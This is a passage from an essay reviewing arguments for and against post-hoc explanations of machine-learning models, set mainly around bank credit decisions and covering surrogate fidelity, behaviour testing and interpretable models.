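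Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating explanation from understanding. In the traditional philosophical sense, an explanation has to be true, and Páez thinks complex black boxes can't be explained in that sense. The requirement for understanding is less strict. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions, but passengers can plan a journey with it as long as the lines, stations and interchanges are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed.

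Páez attaches conditions to this defence. A surrogate has to fit the original well enough, be comprehensible to its intended users and come with a full account of its limits. Páez also doubts that people can understand a decision by changing a few inputs and watching the output, since they would be generalising from a handful of cases. They need some grasp of the whole model, which they can get from a global surrogate. This is awkward for the defence, because Rudin's first step applies best to global surrogates. And an applicant who only wants to know whether a smaller loan would be approved doesn't need to understand the whole model, because the bank can run it again with the smaller amount.

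The critics answer that scientists know where their idealisations fail. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin and roughly atmospheric pressure, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of molecules. Compressing the same gas into one litre raises the difference to about 11%. A chemist can look up these errors and switch equations.

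A refused applicant who reads "card balances high relative to limits" doesn't know how far the approximation extends or which features it left out. Páez quotes Mittelstadt and colleagues, who say that a local approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to someone who doesn't understand its limitations.

This answer holds for most applicants but not for every user. A data scientist can measure a surrogate's error for different groups and income ranges, and then use the surrogate much as a chemist uses the gas law. The bank can also do some of this checking for the applicant. Before it sends her a reason, it can change the feature cited and confirm that the original model's prediction for her changes. Without such checks, the comparison with science gives the bank little support, because scientists don't trust a model just because it is simple.

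### The defence from medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help doctors without reproducing a model's reasoning. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions on chest X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately when heat maps accompanied the AI's predictions. The radiologists followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. In another study, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

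These results show that explanations can be useful, which is all Hatherley and colleagues claim. A heat map that points to a real lesion helps a radiologist whether or not the model relied on that lesion, because the radiologist can examine the X-ray. But a loan applicant has no comparable way to check the bank's reasons.

Hatherley and colleagues also say that critics hold explanation models to a higher standard than people. Doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and can be biased or overconfident, but hospitals rely on them. This is a fair point against anyone who would ban post-hoc explanations while accepting a doctor's account at face value. However, a higher standard is at least achievable for models, because a hospital can rerun a model on an altered case, which it can't do with a doctor's mind.

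An example in one of their footnotes shows the limits of the defence. A manager rejects an upgrade, saying there is no money, but really fears that the change would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money might be a good justification for the decision, but finding the money wouldn't change it. An applicant who spends a year improving a feature that the bank's model ignores is like an employee who looks for that money.

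Hatherley and colleagues propose several safeguards, though they don't think any of them, or explanation itself, would solve the whole problem of opaque medical AI. A hospital could make doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, show them several explanations instead of one, or tell them how developers designed and tested the system.

### Trust based on tested behaviour

A third position is that people can trust a model without any explanation. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who at first check their pulse after getting a pacemaker gradually come to trust the device. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses these examples to argue that trust should depend on how a model behaves.

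Shen starts from a "contract" that states what the user wants the model to do, on which cases, and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is then

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls each piece of evidence a *behaviour certificate*, which could be a test on new data or a mathematical proof about the model's outputs. In Shen's view, being able to run the model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and being able to read it is not required or enough on its own.

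For a bank, testing the predictive model directly is often better than studying explanations. To learn whether postcode affects decisions, the bank can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If 300 randomly chosen pairs show no difference in decisions, it can be 95% confident that changing postcode in this way affects fewer than about 1% of applicants. Because the test uses the predictive model itself, nobody has to judge whether a surrogate is faithful.

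But somebody has to think of testing postcode. The bank might not suspect that its model uses, say, the time of day an application arrives, and an explanation could reveal this. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing, since ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Shen acknowledges that interpretability can require less data and can help when people can't fully specify what they want. But users then also have to decide whether to trust the explanation.

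Testing also doesn't replace the reasons that lenders owe applicants. A certificate that the model predicts defaults accurately may justify the bank's reliance on the model, but a refused applicant can't use it to learn why she was refused or to find a mistake in her file.

### Recent warnings about explanations

In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability". They point out the irony of adding a second layer of complex technology to make the first easier to understand. They say an explanation can go wrong in seven ways: it can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked.

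Unfaithful and unstable explanations arise when a method describes the model poorly, but the other problems would remain even if every explanation were exactly true. In one of their examples, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her if she had earned more than $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked to borrow $100,000 less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man. Both statements could be true of the model. An interpretable model would help here only if the bank let her or a regulator read it.

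The opposite danger is an explanation that is true but useless to the person who gets it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which presents a system for identifying fake reviews, describes a dilemma in which explanations tend to be either faithful but unusable or friendly but only loosely connected to the model.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) suggests making the choice easier by deciding what an explanation is for before designing or judging it. A loose summary may be good enough to help a developer find faults, while a notice of refusal has to name the right factors, even if the list is dull. Deciding the purpose first stops a vendor from using success at one purpose as evidence of success at another, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

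### When an interpretable model is accurate enough

If an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, the bank can avoid most of these problems by using it. Rudin says this is common when the data are a table of meaningful features, and in 2018 she reported that she had never come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

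According to Rudin, a rule with three conditions is as accurate as COMPAS. One such rule, which a computer derived from the data, predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The accuracy of such a simple rule is a strong argument against keeping a score like COMPAS secret. It is weaker evidence that simple rules can match modern black boxes, because Northpointe told Rudin and colleagues that COMPAS is a logistic regression with some transformed inputs. But Rudin and colleagues add that more powerful machine learning doesn't predict reoffending better than simple rules either.

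In credit, the results are mixed. In 2018, the scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models of home-equity borrowers. A Duke team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. But on Blattner and colleagues' credit bureau data, boosted trees ranked borrowers by risk five percentage points better than logistic regression. That is a large difference for a lender, although a more flexible interpretable model might have narrowed it. On Kaur and colleagues' census data, for instance, a generalized additive model and boosted trees were almost equally accurate.

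Researchers still disagree about whether black boxes generally perform better than interpretable models. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* calls the superior performance of black boxes a myth that helps vendors sell post-hoc explanations. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says interpretable algorithms can't adequately model many interesting real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The answer can also change as new models appear. A bank choosing a model today would have to consider large networks pretrained on many tables, which Rudin's 2018 comparisons did not include.

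A lender can train a good interpretable model on its own data and measure what it would lose by using it, without settling the general question. Requirements such as few features and whole-number points can make the best model much harder to find, and Rudin and Carlson suggest that this extra difficulty is the main reason most people never try. Their example is a six-item score for predicting seizures in intensive care. An algorithm chose the items and their points, and a doctor can add up the points by hand.

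*No silver bullet* points out that interpretable models can need explaining too. For example, the tree that refuses anyone with very high balances or a recent bankruptcy checks the balances first. For an applicant with only a bankruptcy, the path through the tree is "balances not very high, recent bankruptcy", but the bankruptcy alone was enough for a refusal. A program can work this out exactly from the tree's rules, so the explanation doesn't have to be an approximation.

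### When there is no readable substitute

Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text. Rudin and Carlson describe a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head and throat, with typical examples from its training data. The network adds up these similarities to make its prediction, so the comparisons it displays are part of the prediction and don't come from a second model. Users can still rely on such a system too much, as some radiologists did when Gallée and colleagues showed them similar explanations of wrong predictions.

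Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," and thinks Rudin's advice comes from a time when developers could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box. But Leonelli doesn't accept post-hoc explanations as the alternative. Someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation made by a different system, so even a successful challenge may leave the decision unchanged.

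Leonelli proposes letting the language model read documents but not make the decision. Experts would first build a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts such as income and residency affect the probability of an outcome. The language model would extract those facts from an application for benefits, and the network would calculate the result and send contradictions back to be rechecked. More simply, a bank could have a language model read payslips and then enter the income figure into an ordinary scorecard. An applicant could then see the figure, correct it and have her score recalculated.

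The language model might still misread the payslip, and nobody would know why. Leonelli calls the translation from text into the network's variables the least certain part of the design, and the paper works through a scenario instead of testing a finished system. The approach also works only for decisions that depend on a manageable list of facts. It won't help when the text is the product, such as medical advice or a summary of a legal case. There, people can check the text against its sources, test the model's behaviour, or use a second model to explain it, including the activation explainers whose descriptions often contain false statements.
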